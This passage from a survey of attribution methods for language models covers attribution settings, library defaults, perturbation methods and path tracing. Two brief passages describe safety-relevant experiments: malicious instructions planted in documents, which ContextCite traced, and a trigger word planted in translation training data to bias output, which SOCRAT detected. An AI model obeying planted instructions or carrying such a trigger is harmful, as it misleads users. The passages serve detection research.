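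Averaging the attributions over steps does not help, because it only divides the sum by the number of tokens. This makes outputs of different lengths comparable but does not change how the input words rank. Averaging the absolute values, as in the last column, prevents the cancellation, but it hides whether a word's effect was positive or negative. In a long text, many small, meaningless effects can also add up to a sizeable score. It is safest to keep the scores for each output token and use the total only as a summary.

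A sum also gives every token equal weight. If a user wants to know where one date in a 60-token summary came from, the score for the whole summary includes 50-odd terms unrelated to the date. Restricting the sum to the date removes those terms, but everything before the date then becomes part of the prefix, and the user must decide how to handle it.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that every attribution for a generative model should come with a statement of what it explains, which he calls an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

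- S, the model score, such as a logit, a log-probability or a difference between two logits.
- C, the conditioning, meaning whatever the method holds fixed.
- O, the output to explain, such as one token or a whole sentence.
- P, the process by which the model generates text.
- E, the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive attribution.

A token that is held fixed stays in the model's input with its real value, and the model still uses it, but the attribution method does not vary it. With integrated gradients, this means setting the token's baseline to its real embedding, which makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula zero, and therefore the token's attribution too. The remaining scores describe what the prompt contributed given the fixed prefix, not everything that led to the output token being explained.

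For models that write from left to right, Nguyen distinguishes three settings. Applied to a model that receives the instruction to translate "The dog is black." and writes "Le chien est noir.", they look like this:

| Setting | Score | Held fixed | Eligible for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of "noir" after "Le chien est" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
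| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of "noir" after "Le chien est" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Span-level prompt | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | the whole French sentence | the prompt |

The local setting is suited to finding what helped the model predict its next token. In Nguyen's illustration, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because those words make a masculine adjective likely. The prompt-conditioned setting is suited to finding which English word accounts for "noir", given the French so far, and there the attribution concentrates on "black". In the span-level setting, attribution to "dog" is as justified as attribution to "black", because the target also includes "chien".

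In all three rows, the model takes a prompt and generates one token after another. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole text over several rounds. They have no next token, so Nguyen defines separate settings for them. One setting is for identifying which round committed the model to answering "Paris" rather than another capital.

Contrastive explanation is a choice of score, and a user can combine it with any of the settings. For example, a user can ask why the model wrote "noir" and not "blanc" while holding the French prefix fixed. Holding the prefix fixed removes the attribution it would receive, and the contrast removes the influence that the two adjectives share.

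### How much the answer changes

The self-attribution fallacy means treating a local next-token attribution as if it came from the prompt-conditioned setting. A developer who wants to know how a source document led to an invented fact in a summary should choose that fact as the output to explain, assign attribution only to the document, and hold the summary's earlier words fixed. Measuring how the document contributed by shaping those earlier words requires tracing influence through the generated text.

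Nguyen's shares of 29% for the model's own earlier tokens and 25% for the question belong to the local setting. The target score was the logit of each token, the model was OLMoE-1B-7B, and the questions came from Natural Questions Open, a public set of questions with short answers. A general instruction at the start of the prompt received another 10%. The remaining 36% went to the formatting tokens that mark where each chat turn begins and ends, much of it to the first token, which draws attention although it carries no content.

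Nguyen then changed one element of the contract at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. The Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible, or held fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Logit, or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit, or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
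| Log-probability, or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The first row matters in practice because deleting the prefix's scores from a local attribution does not always give the prompt-conditioned one. It does with gradient times input, because the gradient at the real input is the same whatever the user holds fixed. Integrated gradients in the local setting fade out the prefix together with the prompt, so they evaluate the prompt's words next to a partly faded prefix, and deleting the prefix's scores afterwards does not undo this. Shapley values have the same problem if the method removes prefix words along with prompt words.

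The last row is the most surprising. A log-probability is only another way of writing a probability, yet on average barely two of the top five tokens were the same. The likely reason is the factor $p(y_t)$ in the gradient of the probability, which gives more weight to the part of the path where the token is already probable.

These figures come from one method, one model and short factual answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since integrated gradients do not satisfy completeness on this mixture-of-experts model. But the gradients of the three scores differ by definition, so the direction of the result does not depend on the experiment. The contract does not specify which setting to choose, and Nguyen says the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

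### What Inseq and Captum choose by default

Most users never specify which part of the output to explain or which score to use, because their software sets defaults. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a library for explaining models that generate text. The library produces a table with a score for every pair of an input token and an output token. Users can limit the analysis to part of the output, combine word pieces into words, and supply a text that the model did not write to see how the input would support it. Inseq's *Step Functions* lists a wide range of scores, including logits, probabilities, the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) and contrastive differences.

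By default, Inseq explains the probability of each output token. According to its introductory guide, whether it also scores the prefix depends on the type of model. Encoder-decoder models, which include many dedicated translation systems, read the source text in a separate part of the network, and for these Inseq leaves the prefix out unless the user asks for it. Most large language models are decoder-only, with the prompt and the output in one continuous sequence, and for these Inseq always scores the prefix. The same command therefore produces a prompt-conditioned attribution for an encoder-decoder translator and a local next-token attribution for a decoder-only one. Someone comparing the two could easily conclude that the language model relies less on the source, when the difference comes from the settings.

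The default display discards more information. For gradient methods, Inseq replaces each token's attribution vector with its length, which removes the sign, and then scales the scores to add up to one for every output token. Raw scores of 2 and 1 and raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 both become 0.67 and 0.33, so the reader cannot tell an output token that depends heavily on the input from one that hardly depends on it. Losing the sign is worse in a contrastive explanation, because the sign shows which of the two words an input token favours. Users can select a different way of combining the scores, but they have to know that they need one.

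The gradient formulas and the correlation of 0.62 that Nguyen found show that switching from logits to probabilities affects the attributions, although Inseq's tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* says it does not. The tutorial's contrastive example subtracts probabilities, whereas Yin and Neubig subtracted logits, which Inseq also supports. Both versions match the two texts token by token unless the user supplies another alignment. This works for "il manager" against "la manager" in Italian, but it is less clear what to do when a model splits "helpless" into two pieces and "helpful" into three. The Inseq guide calls this an open research question.

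Captum, a general explanation library, lets the user decide what counts as one feature and what should replace it, as Miglani and colleagues describe. For example, "Palm Coast" can be a single feature, replaced by another city. The default score is the log-probability of the whole output. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, if the user doesn't specify an output, the model generates one, with a default limit of 25 tokens. To explain a longer answer, the user has to raise the limit or supply the answer. Otherwise, the scores will cover only the tokens within the limit.

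For most methods, Captum returns scores for each output token as well as the total, so users can see when a word's effects on different tokens cancel out. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the regression-based estimate of Shapley values, it returns only the total. Admoni and colleagues used Captum's LIME for part of their study, so the resulting attributions for long explanations cannot show whether a word with a low score had no effect or had effects that cancelled out.

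Captum returns attribution scores only for the prompt, although Nguyen groups it with Inseq among the tools that typically use the local next-token setting, where the prefix can also receive them. Captum's source code shows that its perturbation methods change only the prompt and rescore the same output tokens, while its gradient methods drop the scores of earlier output tokens before returning a result. Captum users are therefore less exposed to the self-attribution fallacy, but they also can't tell from these scores how much the model relied on its own earlier words.

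## What can be learned by changing the input and watching the output?

A customer of a commercial translation service can change a word in the source sentence, send it again and compare the two translations, even though they cannot compute the model's gradients and often cannot see its probabilities. Explanation methods that work this way, such as LIME for classifiers, only need to query the model. For structured outputs, they must also measure how far the output changed. For each changed input, the model can either generate a new output (regeneration) or rescore the original one.

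### Learning from similar sentences

SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2017, has the model generate a new output for each changed input. Its explanations are small groups of input and output words that depend on each other.

It begins with a variational autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder turns a sentence into a mean vector *μ* and a spread *σ*. SOCRAT then samples vectors near the mean,

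$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\alpha\sigma))$$

and the decoder turns each one back into a sentence. A larger *α* gives more varied sentences. Training teaches the network to decode nearby vectors into similar sentences, which an ordinary autoencoder does not reliably do. Given "Students said they looked forward to his class", it produced variations such as "Some students said they really went to his class". The translator being explained then translates each variation.

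Next, SOCRAT estimates which input tokens predict each output token. For every token $y_j$ of the original translation, it fits a logistic regression:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma(\theta_j^{\top} \phi(\tilde{x}))$$

Here *σ* is the sigmoid function, $\tilde{x}$ is a variation and $\tilde{y}$ is its translation. The vector $\phi(\tilde{x})$ has a 1 for each original input token that remains in the variation and a 0 for each that does not. The weight $\theta_{ij}$ therefore measures how strongly the presence of input token *i* predicts output token *j*. If a word remains in nearly every variation, there is little evidence about what happens without it. The regression is Bayesian, so it gives each weight an estimate and a margin of uncertainty $\hat{\theta}_{ij}$.

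To make the resulting graph of input and output tokens readable, SOCRAT splits it into groups, cutting the weakest links it can. A link that looks weak may be strong in reality, so the method also prepares for up to *Γ* of the cut links being as strong as their margins allow:

$$\min_{\text{partitions}} \left[ \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{cut}} \theta_{ij} + \max_{|S| \le \Gamma} \sum_{(i,j) \in S,\ \text{cut}} \hat{\theta}_{ij} \right]$$

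It then ranks the groups by how weakly they connect to the rest, so the reader sees the most self-contained ones first.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a black box whose workings they knew, a dictionary that maps about 130,000 English words to their pronunciations. They aligned letters with sounds by hand for 100 words and checked whether SOCRAT recovered the links. Its error rate was ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment system trained on the whole dictionary, which is a good result for a method that uses only one word and its close variations. However, the variations were real dictionary words, at most two edits away from the original, so the test did not assess the quality of the autoencoder's sentences.

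The translation tests used 100 variations per sentence and three English–German translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural model and a native speaker of German. For the sentence about the students, the groups mostly matched its two phrases for all three translators. There were no correct answers to compare with, so this evidence is only qualitative.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran a clearer test by planting a bias in the training data. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs in which the French used the informal "tu", and added "However" to the start of the English. They then trained a translator on these pairs and a million others that didn't contain "However". The translator used "tu" when translating "However, you might think this is good", and SOCRAT, using 50 variations of the sentence, showed a strong link from "However" to "tu". When they deleted "However", the translation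 became formal, which confirmed the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then looked for real bias in Azure's English–French translator. It tended to use masculine forms for doctors and professors, and feminine ones for people described as charming. SOCRAT found strong links from "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and from "doctor" to "ce" (the masculine "this"). Grammar can explain the second link, because "médecin" is a masculine noun in French and "ce" has to agree with it, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered both links unexplained by grammar. The link from "charming" is better evidence of bias, because the adjective gives no information about the dancer's sex.

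### Explaining one region at a time

SOCRAT explains the whole output at once, while *EXSEQREG* (Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2020) starts from one prediction and the list of word positions it concerns, called a region. The main test was named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations. In the Turkish sentence "Henüz Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu'nda oynamamıştı" ("She or he had not played at the Ali Sami Yen Stadium yet"), the stadium's name occupies the region (2, 3, 4, 5). A region may also skip words or cover the whole sentence.

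EXSEQREG uses the region to turn structured prediction into classification. The Turkish tagger gives each word one of 13 labels, which combine three entity types with the word's place in the name, plus a label for words outside any name. Four words have 13⁴, or 28,561, possible label sequences. EXSEQREG keeps only those that make the four words a single entity, which leaves one sequence per type. It adds up the tagger's scores for each sequence and applies a softmax to get three probabilities. The explanation can then show why the tagger labels the stadium a location rather than a person, but not why it ends the name at the fifth word, because all three remaining sequences end there.

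EXSEQREG removes one grammatical tag at a time, such as case or number, from all the words in the region. It records the change in probability each time and fits a linear regression to the changes. The regression codes a tag as 1 if it is present, −1 if the method removed it, and 0 if it was never there. LIME uses 0 for both removed features and those that were never there.

Since the method removes only one tag at a time, the regression adds little to occlusion. If removing tag *m* changes the probability by $\Delta_m$, solving the regression gives the tag a score of

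$$w_m = c - \tfrac{2}{5}\Delta_m$$

where *c* is the same for every tag in the region. The ranking is therefore identical to occlusion's, but the constant can distort the sizes. In a toy example from Güngör and colleagues, removing one feature raises the probability by 0.3 and removing the other lowers it by 0.1. Their scores are −0.08 and +0.08, although the first feature had three times the effect.

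On Finnish data, the results for locations made linguistic sense. Five of the seven highest-ranked tags were grammatical cases, including those that mean "in", "into" and "out of". Güngör and colleagues also compared the important tags for the five most common entity types with the hand-written rules of another Finnish tagger. Only 45% of the tags appeared in the corresponding rules, and the share ranged from 100% for locations to 12.5% for times.

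In a further test, they deleted each of the two top-ranked location tags from the data in turn and retrained the tagger. They expected this to do more damage than deleting tags with middling ranks, but on average it did less, by 1.3 and 1.1 points of F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall). They suggest that related tags made up for the missing ones. Retraining also produces a different model, so the test doesn't establish what the original model relied on.

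### Regenerating or rescoring

Suppose a user changes "The dog is black" to "The cow is black". The French translation changes from "Le chien est noir" to "La vache est noire", because "vache" is feminine. If a method generates a new translation, "noir" disappears, so "dog" gets some of the credit for it. If a method instead rescores the original translation, it computes the probability of "noir" after "Le chien est". That prefix still contains a masculine noun, so changing the animal should have little effect. Both results are correct, because the animal determines the form of the adjective through the French noun.

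Regenerating therefore shows how the output would have been different. It captures influence that passes through the prefix and the effects of beam search, re-ranking and any other decoding step. It requires only the output text. However, it misses any change too small to alter the words, and if the model samples its outputs at random, two runs on the same input may differ anyway.

Rescoring measures how well the changed input still supports the exact original text. It can detect small changes, but it requires the model's probabilities for a text of the user's choosing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a service that returns only the few most probable tokens at each position may not be enough, because the original token may no longer be among them after a large change. Rescoring is usually faster, but not for diffusion language models. Nguyen notes that rescoring with these models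 means running the whole chain of refinements again.

### Turning a changed text into a number

MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues' framework for generative models, can use either approach. It uses a function called a scalarizer to turn the model's response into a number. If probabilities are available, the scalarizer computes the average log-probability of the original output's tokens. Otherwise, the model generates new text and the scalarizer measures how similar it is to the original output.

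They tried several measures of similarity. The simplest compares one vector for each text. BERTScore compares the vectors of individual tokens in context, and BARTScore uses a second model to estimate how probable the original output is, given the new one. Another measure estimates whether one text logically follows from the other.

The choice of scalarizer affects the explanation. The log-probability scalarizer and the text-based scalarizers ranked the parts of the input noticeably differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the log-probability scalarizer where probabilities are available, because it performed well whichever scalarizer they used for the evaluation. BERTScore came closest to it in their summarisation test, so it is a possible substitute where probabilities are unavailable.

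The users in their study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at one company, had a different preference. They saw summaries with explanations highlighted in the source article. Between 55 and 60% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary, against 34 to 35% for log-probability. The participants could not see what the model had relied on, so their answers measure plausibility.

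MExGen handles long inputs by scoring whole sentences first, then splitting up to three of the highest-scoring ones into phrases of at most ten words and scoring everything again. For question answering, it splits only the top sentence, into single words. At each level, C-LIME, its version of LIME, makes ten changed inputs per unit. It usually changes no more than three units at a time, so the changed inputs stay close to the original.

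In a removal test, where higher is better, C-LIME scored 14.7 on news summaries from a small model, against 10.7 for PartitionSHAP. Removing one unit at a time scored 14.1 with a tenth of the model calls, so most of the gain with this model seems to come from using sentences and phrases as units. The extra calls mattered more with a larger summariser, where C-LIME scored 21.3, PartitionSHAP 20.0 and single removals 18.4.

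### Removing half the sentences

A language model that answers questions from documents may have a hundred sentences in front of it, of which two or three matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a method around this. Each trial keeps or removes every sentence with equal probability, so about half of them disappear, and the model rescores its original response. With $v_i$ as the list of ones and zeros that records which sentences trial *i* kept, and $p_i$ as the probability of the response in that trial, ContextCite fits

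$$\min_{w,b} \sum_i \left( \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - w^{\top} v_i \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The logarithm puts the probability on an unlimited scale, which suits a linear surrogate. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and the nonzero weights are the explanation. Because so few weights matter, the method needs few trials. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of trials needed should grow in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

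A user can also select one statement in the response. ContextCite then scores only that statement's tokens, holding the earlier part of the response fixed. It uses the same 32 trials for every statement.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method with two language models on two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries, using up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 trials, it matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one unit at a time. When the units were individual words, it still matched or beat the other methods, but its surrogate model predicted the effect of removals less accurately. Their explanation is that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

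They also hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. In one of the failures, a model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so the explanation was probably right.

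Removing many sentences at once helps when a document repeats itself. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its trials. Suppose support for the answer is 1 when either sentence is present and 0 when neither is. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.5, which shows that they matter, but the fit is poor because it predicts 1.25 with both sentences and 0.25 with neither. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few trials to check the surrogate's predictions.

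### Unnatural inputs

At high values of *α*, SOCRAT's autoencoder turned the sentence about the students into "What having they: visit to his language?" Translating that reveals little about how the system handles normal English. Even better variations are a problem, because the regression only includes which of the original words are missing. For "Students know they looked forward to his meal", it accounts for the loss of "said" and "class" but not for the addition of "know" and "meal", which also affect the translation.

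Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text, but it can change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Deletion also shifts token positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by blocking attention to the chosen tokens while leaving them in place, but that requires access to the model's internals.

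Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps with plausible words, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

Even a natural-looking edit can mislead, because models sometimes react to any change. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring the effect of edits that should not affect the output. If rewording a sentence without changing its meaning lowers the score as much as deleting a word does, the deletion is weak evidence that the word mattered.

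### Same meaning, different words

SOCRAT checks only whether each token in the original output reappears after the input changes. If the translation model then outputs "auto" instead of "voiture", SOCRAT counts "voiture" as missing, even though both words mean "car".

Rescoring has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and after a change to the input it splits that probability equally between the original wording and a paraphrase. The probability of the original wording falls to 0.4, and its log-probability falls by 0.69, although the answer means the same. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two, so a sentence whose removal caused this shift would count as relevant.

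The problem probably grows with the length of the output, since longer texts allow more paraphrases. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) studies models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. It scores each word of a regulation by how much deleting that word lowers the log-probability of the entire script. Many scripts do the same job with different variable names, so part of a drop in log-probability may come from the names rather than from what the script does.

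Similarity measures handle paraphrases better, but they can miss small differences that matter, such as the one between "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily". A user who cares about the dose would do better to rescore the number alone.

### Counting the model calls

An article might have 800 tokens in 30 sentences, with a summary of 60 tokens. If MExGen splits three of those sentences into five phrases each, its second round has 42 units, made up of 27 sentences and 15 phrases.

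| Method | Changed inputs | Decoding steps if the model regenerates |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one sentence at a time | 30 | 1,800 |
| ContextCite | 32 | rescores only |
| MExGen with C-LIME, sentences only | 300 | 18,000 |
| MExGen with C-LIME, sentences then phrases | 720 | 43,200 |
| Removing one token at a time | 800 | 48,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for sentences | 1.07 billion | 64 billion |

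With rescoring, each changed input takes one pass through the model, so the middle column also gives the number of passes. Regenerating takes about 60 steps per changed input, one for each token of the new summary. The later steps take little computation, because the model can store its computations for the article, but they have to run one after another. SOCRAT's 100 variations would not be enough here, because it would have to estimate 800 weights from them for each word of the summary.

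*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation needed to remove one source at a time. Reusing stored computations saves about half the work, because the text before the removed sentence has not changed. Scoring paragraphs before sentences saves more. If an article has ten paragraphs of equal length and the user keeps the best two, the method removes each of the ten paragraphs in turn from the full text, then each of six sentences from a text a fifth as long. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On one question-answering data set, the two had a correlation of 0.97.

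Letting a small model rescore the large model's response saves the most computation. Combined, these techniques made the computation more than 300 times faster in some settings. However, the small model's scores show which sentences the small model relies on, and the large model may rely on different ones. A safer option is to use the small model only to discard unpromising sentences and let the large model score the rest. When Liu and colleagues discarded half of the sources this way, they kept about 90% of the important ones.

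## How is influence followed through the other parts of the output?

When a model translates "The cow is black" as "La vache est noire", the word "cow" can influence "noire" in two ways. It may directly change the probability of "noire" at the step where the model writes that word. It can also have an indirect influence through another part of the output, because "cow" led the model to write "vache", a feminine noun that takes "noire" rather than "noir". Rescoring the original translation shows only the direct influence.

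### Multiplying along the paths

Suppose an attribution method has measured how much each French word depended on the words before it. The figures below are invented and omit "The", "is" and "est" for simplicity. Each row adds up to 1.

| Word written | cow | black | La | vache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La | 1.0 | 0 | | |
| vache | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | |
| noire | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Black" has a much higher direct score for "noire" than "cow" does. To include indirect influence, one multiplies the scores along each path from "cow" to "noire" and adds the products.

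| Path | Product |
|---|---|
| cow → noire | 0.10 |
| cow → La → noire | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| cow → vache → noire | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| cow → La → vache → noire | 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Total | 0.60 |

"Black" influenced neither "La" nor "vache", so its total stays at 0.40, and "cow" now ranks first. If *A* is the matrix of direct scores, with a row and a column for every token, then *A*² contains the products for paths with two links and *A*³ those for paths with three. The totals are

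$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because no token can influence an earlier one.

Walker and Ewetz use this formula in CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE runs an ordinary attribution method for every generated token, scoring both the prompt and the text generated so far. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each row by its sum and computes *Y*. To explain several tokens together, it adds their rows. In their experiments, they applied CAGE to sentences rather than tokens to save computation.

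Setting negative scores to zero and rescaling the rows stops the products from growing very large or switching sign. Raw scores can exceed 1, and three links that each score 3 multiply to 27. Dropping both adjustments removed about half of CAGE's advantage on one model when the scores came from deleting sentences, but made almost no difference when they came from a method that combines attention and integrated gradients. The adjustments also discard information. A word that counts against an output token gets a score of zero, and the prompt always receives a total of 1, even for a token that the model mostly recalled from its training.

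Multiplying also treats influence as linear, although the "12" in the pens problem depends on the "3" and the "4" jointly. Walker and Ewetz accept this simplification and present CAGE as an abstraction rather than a description of what the network computes.

They tested it on arithmetic word problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. Their coverage measure is the share of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. The average gain of 40% is on this measure, and most of it came from methods that delete or replace sentences. With integrated gradients, coverage rose for two of the four models and fell slightly for the other two.

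A second test, RISE, removes parts of the input, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the probability of the original output after each removal. The result is the area under the probability curve, so a lower number means the probability fell sooner. A variant, MAS, also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the drops in probability. CAGE beat the sum of direct scores in all 120 comparisons on these two measures, but the average gains were smaller, at 11 to 16%.

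### Long chains of reasoning

Language models may write thousands of reasoning tokens before answering. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects an ordinary attribution. They gave Qwen3 8B a task that required finding several facts in a long text, and attributed its correct answers to all the preceding tokens. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. When they ranked only the input tokens, the top 10% contained 26% of the relevant ones if the model had answered directly, and under 10% if it had reasoned first.

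CAGE could trace the influence back, but it needs a separate attribution for each reasoning token. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, explains a whole stretch of text in one pass. It works with the vectors inside the network. At each layer, a token's vector *y* is a sum of contributions, many of them from other tokens, and FlashTrace scores a contribution *z* by how much smaller *y* would be without it:

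$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big)$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. If *y* is (4, 1) and *z* is (3, 0), removing *z* reduces the sum from 5 to 2, so *z* scores 3. If *z* is (−2, 0), removing it increases the sum to 7, so *z* scores 0. FlashTrace therefore does not show opposition either.

FlashTrace explains many tokens at once by adding up their vectors and treating the sum as the target. In each attention head, a source token sends the same vector to every later token, multiplied by a different attention weight, so FlashTrace can add the weights first and compute the vector only once.

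The tracing then goes in steps, or hops. The first hop attributes the answer to the input and the reasoning. The second explains the reasoning tokens, each weighted by its score from the first hop. If $w_I^{(k)}$ are the input's scores from hop *k*, counting from zero, and $\rho_k$ is the share that fell on the reasoning, the final scores are

$$w = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \dots$$

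Suppose 90% of the first hop falls on the reasoning, and 30% of the second hop reaches the input. The input's share rises from 10% to 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37%. The other 63% is still on the reasoning tokens, and the method drops it unless there is a third hop. Pan and colleagues used only one extra hop in their experiments because they found it was usually enough.

For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also compared it with a slower version that traces every reasoning token separately, using questions that require combining several facts. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2 but was slightly less accurate, with a RISE score of 0.128 against 0.116 (lower is better).

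Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, object that following a limited number of hops misses evidence that reaches the answer by many weak paths. Their method, VTrace, explains models that read images as well as text. It adds up all paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE, but it doesn't rescale each row, and it includes a factor that can give longer paths less weight. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap in a photograph divided into 176 patches. The cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st by the single strongest path and 2nd when VTrace added up all paths. This example is a weak argument against FlashTrace, because FlashTrace follows all the reasoning tokens together and limits only the number of hops. VTrace beat FlashTrace in removal tests (0.180 against 0.204 on one benchmark, where lower is better), but it also rescales image scores relative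 to text scores, so the improvement may come partly from that.

### Scoring the reasoning along with the answer

Another way to credit the "3" and the "4" in the pens problem is to use the log-probability of the entire response as the target score. This includes the step where the model wrote "12", which both numbers influence directly. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the words to be explained replaced by an end-of-sequence marker, keeping the response the same. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the words. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference, so a reader can sum them over a sentence or a passage.

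To make the scores add up, DeltaTrace replaces the gradient of each operation in the network with a secant slope. This is the change in the operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the secant slope from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives *x* its full credit of 1. DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass.

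Where an operation multiplies two changing quantities, such as attention weights *P* and value vectors *V*, DeltaTrace uses their averages over the two runs, marked with bars:

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6. The change in the value accounts for 0.8 of this (the average weight, 0.4, times the change of 2), and the change in the weight accounts for the other 0.8 (the change of 0.4 times the average value, 2). The part of the rise that requires both changes is split equally between them, as with Shapley values for two players.

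Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. With Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. Its largest RISE improvement over FlashTrace was on mathematics problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace had the better RISE score on the three tasks that asked for several items at once, but DeltaTrace ranked more of the relevant text near the top on those tasks. The two methods took about the same time.

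The RISE test rescores the full response while replacing words with the same end-of-sequence marker, so it measures something very close to the quantity that DeltaTrace explains. The result therefore shows that DeltaTrace explains that quantity well, not that it follows indirect influence. When the whole response is the target, DeltaTrace does not trace influence from the reasoning to the answer. If a model explores a dead end before solving a problem, DeltaTrace also credits the words that prompted the dead end, whereas FlashTrace gives little weight to reasoning that did not influence the answer.

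The comparison also casts doubt on how much recursion helps. One of the other methods, Information Flow Routes (IFR), measures contributions in a similar way to FlashTrace but doesn't trace back through the reasoning. On a task that requires following a variable through two assignments, Pan and colleagues found that the top 10% of tokens contained 14% of the relevant text with IFR and 70% with FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues also used the top 10%, and found 81% with IFR and 72% with FlashTrace, even though they allowed FlashTrace three hops. They explained only the answer tokens and ranked only the tokens of the passage, which may explain part of the difference. Because the ranking of the two methods reversed when the set-up changed, there is reason for caution about both results.

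### Conversations with many turns

An assistant that uses software tools may repeat information several times before it answers. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a conversation in which an airline's assistant tells a customer in turn 28 that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single attribution over the whole conversation gives the highest score to turn 27, which confirms that the booking was cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. The statement about the refund rests on turn 24, where the assistant decided that the customer was eligible. It based that decision on the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance record a tool returned in turn 9.

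Tokengeist, their method, finds such chains by repeating an ordinary attribution:

1. It attributes the claim to the earlier turns and keeps up to three with the highest scores.
2. If one of them comes from the user or the system prompt, the search stops there.
3. If it comes from a tool, the search moves to the assistant's turn that called the tool.
4. If it comes from the assistant, Tokengeist explains that turn in the same way, up to a depth of eight.

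Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. It found between 82 and 94% of the original sources, while a single attribution found between 11 and 38%. Some of this gain comes from the set-up, because a single pass keeps at most three turns, while chains in the larger of the two collections averaged nearly seven links. But further experiments indicated that the gain came from the recursion, not from the shortcut for tools.

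Language models produced the reference answers, and three of the researchers reviewed the results for 100 claims. These answers record where the information appears to come from, which may differ from what the assistant relied on. This difference matters more on the larger collection, where GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns but smaller open models computed the attributions. Tokengeist can therefore help someone check the insurance claim against its sources, but it offers less evidence about how GPT-4.1 arrived at that claim.

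### Outputs without an order

CAGE depends on generated text having an order, from the first token to the last. The links of a parse tree have no such order. In the tree for "Casey hugged Kim", changing the head of either "Casey" or "Kim" can change the head of the other, so a path of influence could return to where it started.

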